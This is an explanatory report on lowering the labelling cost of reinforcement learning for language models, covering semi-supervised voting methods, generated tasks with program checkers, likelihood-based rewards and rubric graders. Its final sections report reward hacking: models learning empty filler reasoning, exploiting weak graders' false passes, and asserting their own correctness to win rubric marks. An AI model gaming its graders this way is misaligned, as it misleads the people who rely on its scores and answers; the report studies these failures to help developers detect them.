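| Training of Qwen3-8B-Base | Share labelled | Six maths tests | Three general tests |
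|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 0% | 42.7 | 67.0 |
| Gold answers mixed with majority votes | 10% | 43.2 | 67.8 |
| TraPO | 10% | 43.8 | 67.2 |
| GeoMin without its unlabelled stage | 10% | 46.2 | 67.0 |
| GeoMin | 10% | 47.9 | 69.5 |
| All gold answers | 100% | 46.7 | 70.0 |

GeoMin beat full supervision by 1.2 points in maths and trailed it by 0.5 on the general tests. Removing the unlabelled stage lowered its maths score by only 1.7 points, leaving it within half a point of full supervision with a tenth of the labels and no votes. This may be partly because its first stage gives extra weight to questions where the activations of correct and wrong rollouts are hard to tell apart. Full supervision might have improved with the same weighting, but the researchers did not report such a run.

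TraPO's lead over plain mixing is also smaller in this table than in its original paper, at 0.6 points compared with at least 2.6.

Yang and colleagues put these methods and several label-free ones into one framework, DE-Venus, so that they share training code. Their maths comparison ranks the methods in the same order as *GeoMin* does. On the general tests, it lists full supervision at 69.0 instead of 70.0, so GeoMin leads full supervision by half a point instead of trailing it by half a point. The same researchers worked on TraPO, GeoMin and DE-Venus, so this comparison is not an independent replication.

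### Other subjects and larger models

The most relevant test for a business comes from the DE-Venus work. The task was to predict which range a borrower's credit limit should fall in, using 500 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones. The researchers published only relative scores, where 100 is the result of training on the 500 labelled examples alone. Adding the unlabelled examples with either majority votes or an entropy reward lowered the score to 97, while TraPO raised it to 111 and GeoMin to 114. If the labelled examples alone gave 50% accuracy, GeoMin's result would be 57%. No test-set size or error margin is given, so it is hard to say how reliable the gain is, but it suggests that filtering votes can help outside mathematics.

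*DecomposeRL* (2026) trains a model to check factual claims against documents. Four of its seven rewards need no gold label, so they also work on unlabelled claims, and one of the other three uses a majority vote in place of the label. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) uses a few gold answers to train a classifier that recognises correct reasoning. The classifier then picks the model's best traces on unlabelled problems for SFT.

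The results also vary with the model. In the GeoMin experiments, TraPO scored 39.1 on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning traces, compared with 40.8 for plain mixing and 45.3 for GeoMin. In the TraPO experiments, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 labelled maths questions and 1,000 unlabelled questions from other subjects raised its maths average from 17.1 to 20.7, about the same as with 2,000 labels, but lowered its average on general tests from 21.1 to 18.5. Full supervision also lowered the general average. TraPO's developers recommend it only where training on the labelled questions already works well.

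None of these experiments used a model above 8 billion parameters. A larger model would probably start with more correct votes, which might make the unlabelled questions more useful or leave the model less to learn from them, and nobody has published a test that settles which.

### What 4,000 labels save

The table below shows the TraPO comparison at $100 a label. The compute estimates use TraPO's training times and the earlier rental price of $3 per processor-hour. TraPO gives no training time for 16,000 questions, so that row uses the times for 8,000 and 45,000 questions as lower and upper limits.

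| Training set | Labels | Compute | Maths average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 labelled | $400,000 | About $600 | 43.1 |
| 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled, TraPO | $400,000 | $900–$1,300 | 45.6 |
| 45,000 labelled | $4.5 million | About $1,400 | 45.5 |

TraPO saves $4.1 million compared with labelling the full set, and its compute costs at most about $700 more than training on the 4,000 labels alone. Running 20 trials to find good settings would add about $26,000.

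Few developers would have bought all 45,000 labels, though. The first 4,000 raised the score from 19.0 to 43.1, which is 91% of the improvement from the full set. The other 41,000 added 2.4 points, at about $1.7 million a point. For a developer who would have stopped at 4,000 labels, TraPO would not reduce labelling costs, but it would add 2.5 points for very little money.

A better supervised baseline might narrow that gap. The 4,000 labelled questions were a random sample, and a developer could instead choose questions on which the model's rollouts disagree. The result for 45,000 labels may also be too low. The TraPO paper suggests that many passes over a small set can work better than a few passes over a large one, so the model trained on the large set might have needed longer training.

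### How to check a claimed saving

The most informative comparison is with a model trained on the labelled part alone, with the same labels, number of training steps and amount of tuning as the combined method. A comparison with label-free training can make a method look good even when nearly all of the improvement came from the labels. If a method chooses which questions to label, the developer should also train a model on a random set of labelled questions of the same size, without any votes.

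Both models then need a labelled test set that was not used for training or choosing settings. The developer also needs a second labelled set to tune the thresholds, warm-up length and stopping point. With 500 questions for tuning and 1,000 for the final test, the two sets add $150,000 to the $400,000 for training labels.

The size of the test set limits what it can show. For a model with accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, the 95% margin is about

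$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy, that is 5.2 points with 300 questions and 2.8 points with 1,000. A difference of 2.5 points could easily be chance.

Comparing the two models question by question usually gives a narrower margin of error, because the questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose that on 1,000 questions the combined method alone is right on 90 and the baseline alone is right on 60. The difference is 3 points, with a margin of about 2.4, so the combined method is probably better. With the same proportions on only 300 questions, the margin would be about 4.4 points, so the result would be inconclusive. These margins account only for the choice of test questions. Repeating the training two or three times shows how much the result varies between runs.

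The developer should also decide in advance which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, to test. Wang and colleagues measure success by the score of the best checkpoint in a run, which hides any later collapse. Picking the highest of several scores also inflates the result. If eight checkpoints are equally good but their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 1.4 points too high on average. A safer rule is to choose the checkpoint with the highest score on the tuning set, do the same for the baseline, and run each chosen checkpoint on the final test once.

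## Tasks that a program can generate and check

A majority vote can only reward answers that the model already tends to give. For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is correct even if nobody has worked out the solution in advance. If a program can also generate the tasks, new problems cost little more than the computing time. However, someone still has to build or find the program, and training on its problems may not improve the model at the tasks the developer cares about.

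### Hard to find, easy to check

In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. If the player must use 3, 7, 8 and 50 once each to make 79, there are up to 7,680 ways to order the numbers, choose the operators and place the brackets. Checking a proposed solution, such as 50 + 3 × 7 + 8, takes a single calculation. Solutions are also easier to check than to find in integration, programming and formal proof (He et al.), but the checkers for these tasks guarantee different things.

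| Task | What the program does | What a pass guarantees | What the program can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown puzzle | Evaluates the expression and counts the numbers used | The answer is correct | Nothing, if it enforces every rule |
| Integral | Compares the answer's derivative with the original function at several points | The two nearly agree at those points | Differences elsewhere |
| Code | Runs the tests | The code passes those tests | Faults that no test covers |
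| Formal proof | Checks every step against the rules of logic | The formal statement follows from the axioms | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |

If the integral checker tested only whole numbers, it would accept an answer whose derivative is wrong by sin(πx), because sin(πx) is zero at every whole number. Testing random points instead makes such a mistake very unlikely.

### Puzzle generators

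A generator can often start from an answer and work back to a question. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) presents 400 such generators with their checkers. One composes a random function and differentiates it, and the model must find a function with that derivative. In another task, the model must find a route that visits every point in a network exactly once. The generator draws a random route first and then adds other connections to hide it, so it never has to solve the puzzle. The Sudoku checker tests whether the model's grid follows the rules instead of comparing it with a stored solution, because a puzzle may have several solutions.

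Each generator has a difficulty level, which for the network puzzle sets the number of points. Training starts at the easiest level and adds the next one when the model gets at least 90% of attempts at the current top level right. The model practises on the top four levels it has reached. With a fixed range of easy problems, the model eventually solved them all and stopped learning. Few problems were at a useful difficulty when the fixed range was very wide.

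Zeng and colleagues tested the generators on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 processor-hours of RLVR. Training it for another 1,100 hours with the 400 generators raised its average score on six tests of maths, programming and logic by 3.37 points. Continuing with the original training problems for 3,600 hours instead raised it by only 0.49 points. The gain from the generators is modest, but it is real transfer, because they were built to exercise reasoning rather than to resemble the tests.

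The variety of puzzles mattered more than their number. One generator can produce unlimited sorting problems, but Zeng and colleagues found that models did better on 50 unfamiliar kinds of puzzle as the number of generators used in training rose from 1 to 4, 16 and 256.

They also trained OpenThinker3-1.5B, a distilled model, and found that training on the generators' problems beat training on DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 maths problems, by about two points. They call their approach far more cost-efficient because DeepMath-103K took about $138,000 and 127,000 processor-hours to build, but they don't say what their own generators cost. If each generator took four hours to write at the median coding wage of $60 an hour, all 400 would cost $96,000. In 2025 they tried having language models write the generators, but the results included ambiguous questions and checkers that could not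 handle varied answers. Current models may do better.

### Absolute Zero: a model that writes its own programming tasks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model write its own tasks and used Python to supply the answers. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. For example, the program could multiply a number of minutes by 12 and divide by 60, so that an input of 50 gives an output of 10. Training repeats these steps:

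1. The model sees a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different program with an input.
2. Python runs the program twice. It rejects the task if the program fails, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs.
3. The training software hides one part of the task. The model has to predict the output, find an input that gives the output, or write a program that fits several input–output pairs and a short description.
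4. The model attempts the task several times, and Python checks each attempt. If the input is hidden, any input that produces the right output counts.
5. The model earns a reward for each correct solution. It also earns a reward for writing the task, equal to one minus the pass rate, or zero if every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed.
6. Both rewards update the same model.

The writer of a task therefore receives a reward of 0.875 if the model solves it in one of eight attempts, and 0.125 if the model solves it in seven. Python computes the output, so the method avoids R-Zero's worst problem, which was that a majority vote gave labels to questions that had no answer.

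The table compares the results with those of models trained on problems that people collected. Each code score is the average of three tests, and each maths score is the average of six.

| Starting model | Training | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 collected maths problems | 55.6 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 |
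| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 collected coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 28.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Absolute Zero | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Collected maths problems | 33.7 | 7.2 |

Zhao and colleagues report that the Coder version of Absolute Zero beat the best earlier model by 1.8 points on the average of code and maths. That earlier model was trained from plain Qwen2.5-7B, and Absolute Zero scored 1.8 points below it when trained from the same base. The tasks the model wrote for itself were therefore a good substitute for collected problems, but the record score was partly due to a better starting model.

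Maths scores rose even though none of the tasks were maths problems in the usual sense. But Qwen's maths scores also rise after training with random rewards, so some of the gain may have little to do with the tasks. Llama gained much less. Larger Coder models gained more; the overall average rose by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and about 13 at 14 billion.

Variety in the tasks again mattered more than skill at setting them. Hiding only outputs lowered the plain Qwen model's overall average by 3.5 points, and withholding the earlier tasks lowered it by 3.0. Not training the model to write tasks lowered it by only 1.4.

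### Bugs planted in real software

A model that practises only with a Python interpreter can learn a great deal about Python, but *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a model cannot learn how people organise large programs. Real code repositories contain that knowledge, and many come with tests that can serve as a checker.

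Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, made about 50,000 tasks from 128 Python repositories by adding bugs to working code. They first had an AI agent install each repository and run its tests. Then they changed the code, for example by deleting a condition, undoing an old change, or having a language model rewrite a function from its description. If a test that used to pass now failed, the bug became a task, and a language model could write a bug report for it in the style of a user. About half the attempts produced a usable bug.

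The project spent $1,360 on model fees and took one researcher about 20 hours. The fees included writing bug reports for only 10,000 of the bugs. At 2.5 cents each, reports for every bug would bring the fees to about $2,400, or five cents a task. Hand-built tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each. But the low price depends on years of work by the developers who wrote the repositories and their tests.

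Some inexpensive ways of generating bugs produce better training data than others. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's solutions to each kind of bug. The trained model fixed 5.7% of the real faults in SWE-bench Verified when the bugs came from asking a language model to break a function, and 8.6% to 9.2% with the other three kinds. Similarly, *BugPilot* (2025) reports that bugs an agent caused by accident while adding a feature gave results 2% better than deliberate bugs, with half as many training examples.

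Wei and colleagues trained one model both to plant bugs and to repair them. The model receives a repository with its supporting software installed and has to work out how to run the tests. It then writes a bug and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal it. A program confirms that the bug makes passing tests fail and that every changed file contributes to the failure. When the model repairs the bug, it is given the missing tests as a description of what the code should do.

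This raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The model stayed ahead of one trained on the same repositories with human-written descriptions and tests. Its self-made tasks never described faults in ordinary English, as the benchmarks do, so the skill transferred to a different form of request.

The result depended on people telling the model what sort of bugs to make. When simply asked for bugs, the model mostly made one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and these gave the worst training results. Instructions to remove large pieces of code worked better, and adding bugs based on the repository's history worked best. Rewarding the model for bugs of suitable difficulty made almost no difference. Wei and colleagues suggest that a single pass rate gives the model too little information about how to write a better bug.

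Another way to get variety is to train a model on real mistakes. *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reversed 13,407 bug fixes from 688 repositories and used them to train a model to break working code. After 200 attempts on each file, 88% of the usable bugs were still distinct. Engineers compared bugs from the better of two versions with real ones, and 61% of the time they judged the artificial bug more likely to occur in practice.

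Four coding models solved 17% to 37% of these tasks, compared with 70% to 97% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A bug can be hard to fix because its description is vague, so difficulty alone does not make a task useful for training. *SWE-growth* (2026) notes that the current model may still learn nothing from a valid repair task.

### Mathematics in a formal language

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training questions because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. But a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Most mathematics exists only in ordinary language, so developers have models translate the problems into formal statements. The problems don't need solutions, because the model in training has to find the proofs. According to He and colleagues, AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, trained on millions of automatically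 translated problems.

A bad translation usually does less harm than a wrong gold answer. If it makes the statement false, no proof exists, so no attempt earns a reward. If it changes the problem into a different true one, the model is still rewarded for valid reasoning. Translations that make a problem trivial are worse. For example, if the formal version mistakenly assumes an even prime number greater than 2, the model can prove anything in a line or two and earn the reward, because no such number exists.

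A checker can also verify proofs that people struggle to referee. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after several years the referees were only 99% certain that it was correct. Hales then led the Flyspeck project, which in 2014 completed a formal proof that a computer could check in full.

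People still had to check that the formal statement expressed the Kepler conjecture, but this is far less work than reading the proof. People also wrote the formal proof, so Flyspeck is evidence about checking proofs but not about training models.

### Rewards from existing text

Ordinary text can also supply answers. RPT (He et al.) rewards a model for correctly predicting the next token of a document. Nemotron-CrossThink takes questions and answers about law, physics and social science from the web and turns them into multiple-choice questions. DuPO has the model reconstruct its input from its output, for example by translating a sentence into French and back.

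These checkers measure agreement with a text, which may be wrong or only one of many good continuations. In multiple choice, a guess among four options earns the reward a quarter of the time, whatever reasoning came before it. In a reconstruction task, a model could do well by copying the input unless the checker rejects copies. The supply of text is enormous, but this kind of reward is much less reliable than one from running a program or checking a proof.

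### When a model checks its own answers

If checking is easier than solving, a model may be able to check answers it could not reliably find. He et al. tested this with Countdown arithmetic puzzles, training Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and testing them on 1,000 others. After writing an expression, the model was prompted again to verify it, and its verdict of true or false became the reward.

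Both models did much better than with an entropy reward. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checking. Their accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, while the share of correct expressions kept rising. The runs showed no sign of the collapse that usually follows training on votes or confidence.

The 1.7-billion-parameter base model failed when the checking prompt was a short list of four checks. It succeeded with a longer prompt that told it not to look for a solution of its own, to reject anything that was not an arithmetic expression, and to calculate the result. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions succeeded with either prompt, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to above 80%.

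A few lines of code could have checked these expressions perfectly, so the experiment only tests the principle. The principle would be most useful where no such code exists, but a model's checks may be less reliable there.

### Agreement between solvers

Operations research is the mathematics of planning under limits, such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of trucks. A language model can turn a written problem into variables, constraints and a goal, and a program called a solver then finds the best plan. The solver's result is exact for the model's version of the problem, which may not match the original.

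*Beyond Verified Answers* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses these results to train without gold answers. Its method, SOLID, samples 24 formulations of each problem, runs them all, and rewards the largest group whose results agree. It compares each remaining formulation with one from that group to find the parts that differ, such as a missing constraint. The model then rescores its own response with the group's formulation in view, and training adjusts the tokens in the differing parts based on the new scores.

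On the 166 problems of the OptMATH test, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 14.2% to 24.3%, compared with 19.0% after training on the vote alone. The benefit was smaller on the other tests. On 100 industrial problems, the majority answer from 64 attempts was correct 52% of the time before training and 53% after training with either method.

A solver cannot check whether the formulation matches the request. If a bakery must deliver at least 100 loaves and the model writes "at most 100", the solver will give baking none as the cheapest plan. It also cannot detect a cost copied wrongly from the text or a missing constraint. If most of the 24 formulations contain the same misreading, SOLID rewards it. A formulation that omits a constraint can still give the right result if that constraint does not affect the best plan.

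Before any training, Zhu and colleagues put a formulation in the model's prompt and measured its majority-vote accuracy on the industrial problems. A correct formulation raised accuracy from 52% to 63%, while the majority's formulation lowered it to 51%. The training set also relied on labels, because they kept only problems that another model had solved correctly in one to three of five attempts, and counting correct attempts requires gold answers.

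### What people still have to supply

With these methods, developers pay for each kind of task rather than for each answer. This saves money when one generator or repository yields thousands of useful problems. It saves less when a developer needs many different skills, because each may need its own generator, specification or tests.

Erdil and colleagues argue that procedurally generated tasks are less varied and give weaker rewards than hand-built ones, and they predicted in 2025 that AI laboratories would move away from them. They sell hand-built tasks, so they have an interest in this claim, but the one-line bugs and the experiments with more generators support their point about variety. Wei and colleagues provide a good counterexample, since training a model on bugs it had made itself worked better than training it on human-written descriptions and tests. However, the model made those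 bugs in real repositories, following instructions that people had designed.

The insurer with 400 unpublished claims rules could use the same approach. If an expert and a programmer spent two hours turning each rule into code, at a combined $150 an hour, the work would cost $120,000. A program could then generate any number of claims and calculate the right decision for each, covering every rule many times. The 1,000 demonstrations considered earlier would cost $100,000 and still miss about 33 of the rules.

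Invented claims would be tidier than real ones, which have missing dates and vague descriptions. The insurer would need a few hundred real claims with expert decisions to test whether the model's skill transfers to them. Some rules would also be hard to code. A program can check whether a customer reported a theft within 30 days, but not whether the customer took reasonable care of the car.

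## Open-ended tasks that no program can check

It takes judgement to decide whether a customer took reasonable care of a car, or how good a legal memo or financial analysis is. Two lawyers can write equally good memos that hardly share a sentence, so a checker that compared a model's memo with a stored one would reject nearly every good attempt. The stored memo is a reference answer, meaning one good answer among many acceptable ones.

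Developers have two main ways to get a reward for open-ended tasks. They can measure how much the model's reasoning helps it predict the reference answer, which requires only ordinary question–answer pairs. Or they can have another model grade each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria that usually takes more of an expert's time to prepare.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

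In *Native Reasoning Models*, Wang and colleagues propose a method called Native Reasoning Training (NRT):

1. The model reads a question and writes several reasoning traces.
2. The training software puts the reference answer after each trace, where the model's own answer would have gone.
3. The model processes this text once, which gives the probability it assigns to each token of the reference answer.
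4. A formula combines these probabilities into a score. The software subtracts the score that the answer gets with no trace at all, and treats negative results as zero.
5. GRPO makes the traces with the highest scores more probable. The same update also trains the model to write the reference answer after each trace, much as SFT would.

The objective is

$$J_{\text{NRT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[f(c_1,\dots,c_T)\big],\qquad c_i=P_\theta(y_i\mid q,z,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

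where $z$ is the trace, $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the reference answer and $f$ is the combining formula. Annotators supply only $q$ and $y$, so any collection of demonstrations will do.

Earlier methods used simpler formulas. VeriFree, introduced in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), multiplies the probabilities to get the chance that the model writes the reference answer word for word. If only one wording is correct, this equals the expected reward in RLVR, and calculating it directly is less noisy than sampling an answer and marking it. VeriFree raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in many subjects, from 33.3% to 46.9%. Training with a specialised checker model gave 47.0%.

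Multiplication fails on long answers because the product shrinks with every extra token, as with the confidence rewards described earlier. As a result, hardly any trace receives a noticeable reward.

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the token probabilities instead, because the product is too sensitive to small differences such as an unexpected synonym. Suppose one trace gives three tokens probabilities of 1%, 70% and 90%, and another gives them 5%, 70% and 90%. The second trace's product is five times as large, but its average is only slightly higher (0.550 against 0.537).

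### Why averaging can reward empty reasoning

Averaging can also hide an improvement on the one token that matters. Suppose the reference answer to an insurance question is "Decline the claim", with one token per word. The model cannot reliably predict "Decline", but given that word, it can easily predict the other two. The invented figures below compare no trace, a filler trace such as "Let me answer this", and a trace that works through the policy.

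| Trace | "Decline" | "the" | "claim" | Average | Geometric mean | NRT weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Filler | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Useful | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The useful trace triples the probability of the correct decision but makes the wording slightly less predictable, so its average is lower than with no trace and it receives no reward. The filler trace receives a reward of 0.02. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns this tiny difference into a full-sized advantage, so the model learns to write filler.

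The most successful version of NRT overall weights each token by $-\log c_i^{0}$, where $c_i^{0}$ is the token's probability without a trace. The weights here are 2.30 for "Decline", 0.11 for "the" and 0.05 for "claim". "Decline" therefore counts about 20 times as much as "the", and the useful trace scores much higher than the other. The useful trace also scores higher under the geometric mean, because one very low probability pulls down the whole score.

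Wang and colleagues trained three base models on the same 200,000 question–answer pairs from a public collection. The table gives the models' average scores across general, maths, programming and instruction-following tests.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 36.4 | 40.0 | 46.0 |
| VeriFree | 35.2 | 45.1 | 48.1 |
| RLPR | 35.7 | 43.7 | 50.8 |
| NRT, weighted sum | 39.9 | 46.3 | 56.2 |

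For the two Llama models, the paper's nine listed scores average about two points lower than these figures, but NRT's lead over SFT is about the same either way. During training, RLPR's traces became short and repetitive, as expected from the three-token example, while NRT's stayed long and varied.

These results provide little evidence about legal memos, because most of the tests have answers that a program can check. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K was 29.0% with SFT and 76.0% with NRT, and that difference accounts for nearly half of its average gain. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, it gained only 0.7 points.

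The comparison also relies on Wang and colleagues' own versions of the rival methods. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, RLPR raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over seven tests from 40.9 to 53.6, a point higher than RLVR with a rule-based checker. They skipped questions whose traces all earned similar rewards, which may have helped prevent collapse.

Likelihood-based rewards work less well when answers are long. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, trained models on general instructions and on mathematical proofs. When the reward was VeriFree's product of probabilities, the models learned almost nothing. Using the sum of the log probabilities instead worked only as well as SFT, so the spending on reinforcement learning brought no improvement. The reasoning traces also soon became very short and stayed short, and steps taken to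 keep them long made the results worse.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues did not test NRT's weights, which might do better. But all these rewards depend on the wording of one reference answer. If a trace contains a plan for a sound memo that presents the arguments in a different order, the reference memo becomes harder to predict and the trace gets a lower reward.

### Writing the reasoning backwards

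If annotators have supplied only answers, a model can also write the missing reasoning traces from the question and answer. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a second copy of a model, the inverse model, to do this. The inverse model receives a question and its answer, and training on the original model's attempts makes traces that led to correct answers more probable than those that led to wrong ones. Without this contrast, the inverse model tended to ignore the answer.

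The inverse model then writes one trace for each new question–answer pair. The software keeps the trace only if the original model answers correctly after reading it. The original model then trains on the kept traces by SFT.

Korman tested the method on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that had stopped improving under GRPO. One round raised its pass rate from 8% to 19% on hard Countdown puzzles, which the model had solved in at most a quarter of attempts. Training on the model's own correct attempts gave 13%, and more GRPO gave 23%. But with 32 attempts per puzzle, the model trained with the new method solved up to 87% of the hard ones, compared with 79% for the GRPO model. The model had never solved 17% of the new puzzles, so they were of no use for GRPO training, but the inverse model wrote usable traces for 30% of them.

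The benefit was smaller on GSM8K. The model's pass rate on hard problems rose from 7% to 15%, compared with 13% when it trained on its own correct attempts. Accuracy on the whole test fell from 82% to 76% when the model trained only on the inverse model's traces. A GSM8K answer is a single number that reveals very little of the solution, whereas a Countdown answer is a complete arithmetic expression that reveals most of it.

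The obvious risk is rationalisation, meaning reasoning made up to fit a conclusion. Korman notes that a trace that only repeated the answer would pass the filter. An inverse model that sees "Decline the claim" could invent a plausible breach of the policy unrelated to the expert's decision, and the original model would still reach the right answer after reading it. For a memo, the filter would also need a grader, because a program can't tell whether the original model's version is acceptable. A developer who uses the method on open-ended work should therefore have experts read a sample of the traces.

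### Grading against a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each question its own rubric. A grader model decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $g_k$ is one if the response meets criterion $k$ and zero if it does not, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a common pitfall 0.9.

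One question in their medical set asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood. A formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important, one optional and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. A response that recommends all 780 units could still earn credit for using the formula, citing the patient's details and noting the condition's severity. Its reward would be (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 5.3, or 0.38.

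Partial credit helps GRPO, because eight flawed responses can still earn different rewards. But a dangerous response should not get more than a third of the marks. A developer could set the whole reward to zero for errors that no customer could accept.

Gunjal and colleagues also had the grader read the whole rubric and give one mark out of ten, which usually worked better than adding up the weights. To compare several kinds of supervision, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and tested it on 1,000 others.

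| Training | What experts supplied | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Reference answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's mark out of ten, with no guide | Nothing | 23.9% |
| Grader's mark after reading a reference answer | Reference answers | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from the question alone | Nothing | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | Reference answers | 35.9% |
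| Rubric that doctors wrote | Rubrics | 34.8% |

Model-written rubrics worked about as well as the doctors' rubrics if the model had a reference answer. Rubrics written without one worked no better than a reference answer shown directly to the grader. Experts therefore seem to add most by supplying good answers, which a model can turn into criteria.

The Mercor contractors described earlier spent several hours on each item, which consisted of a question, an ideal answer and a list of criteria. At three hours per item and $90 an hour, 3,500 items would cost $945,000. If experts only answered existing questions, at an hour each, and a model wrote the rubrics, the total would be $315,000 plus a small charge for the model.

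A narrow task may need only one rubric. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a small model at the investment company Vanguard to rewrite users' questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the team turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria. If the experts spent ten minutes on each rewrite, their work would take about 17 hours and cost $1,500.

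The reward combined the rubric with a score for the search results. The trained model found the answer among the top three results up to 6% more often than models trained with right-or-wrong rewards. The gain is small, and the test used general-knowledge questions instead of financial ones. Computing the search score also requires a known answer to each question, although the paper describes the method as needing none. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 100 graded examples are enough on their own.

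### Whether graders agree with experts

One weakness of the HealthBench results is that GPT-4o-mini graded the responses both during training and in the final test, so a model that learned to suit its answers to this grader would score well on both. On the multiple-choice questions of GPQA, where the choice of grader hardly matters, the best rubric method had a relative gain of up to 7% over unguided marks, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

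*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) checked several graders against a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Each panel member agreed with human graders about as closely as human graders agree with each other, scoring 79 to 81 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Grader | Agreement with panel, medicine | Agreement with panel, science |
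|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% |

Most of the weaker graders' errors were false passes. In medicine, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly passed a response in 37.1% of all its judgements and wrongly failed one in 1.0%.

A stronger grader costs more to run, and training requires many judgements. *Rubrics as Rewards* averages 16 responses per question and 7.5 criteria per rubric, so a grader that checks each criterion separately makes 120 judgements each time a question comes up.

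### How models exploit graders

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had the panel re-grade the responses. The training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Every 25 steps, they checked the criteria that the model had newly passed according to the training grader. In medicine, the three panel members unanimously rejected 39% of these new passes at the start and 65% by the end. With gpt-oss-120b as the grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

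Three kinds of grading error were about equally common. The grader passed a response that met only part of a criterion, such as naming an exclusion in the policy without citing the clause, gave credit for something the response only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. Splitting each compound criterion in two should help with the first kind. The stronger grader made the same kinds of error, but only about a seventh as often.

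Models can also earn credit just by praising their own work. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes responses that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. When a grader marked these responses again, with instructions to ignore such claims, their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. At one point in training, all eight responses got full marks on 41.2% of questions, so their scores could no longer be used to rank them.

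A better grader does not fix a rubric that leaves something out. In another comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues, strong graders preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, and the untrained model when they judged responses as a whole. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria reward a response for including something, so a model can gain marks by adding claims, some of them false.

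Several fixes help somewhat. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random 30 to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to tailor its responses to them. This raised the scores given by a stronger grader by up to 3% on one unfamiliar test and 7% on another. *RubricArmor* (2026) corrects faulty criteria before training begins, since changes to the training method don't remove them.

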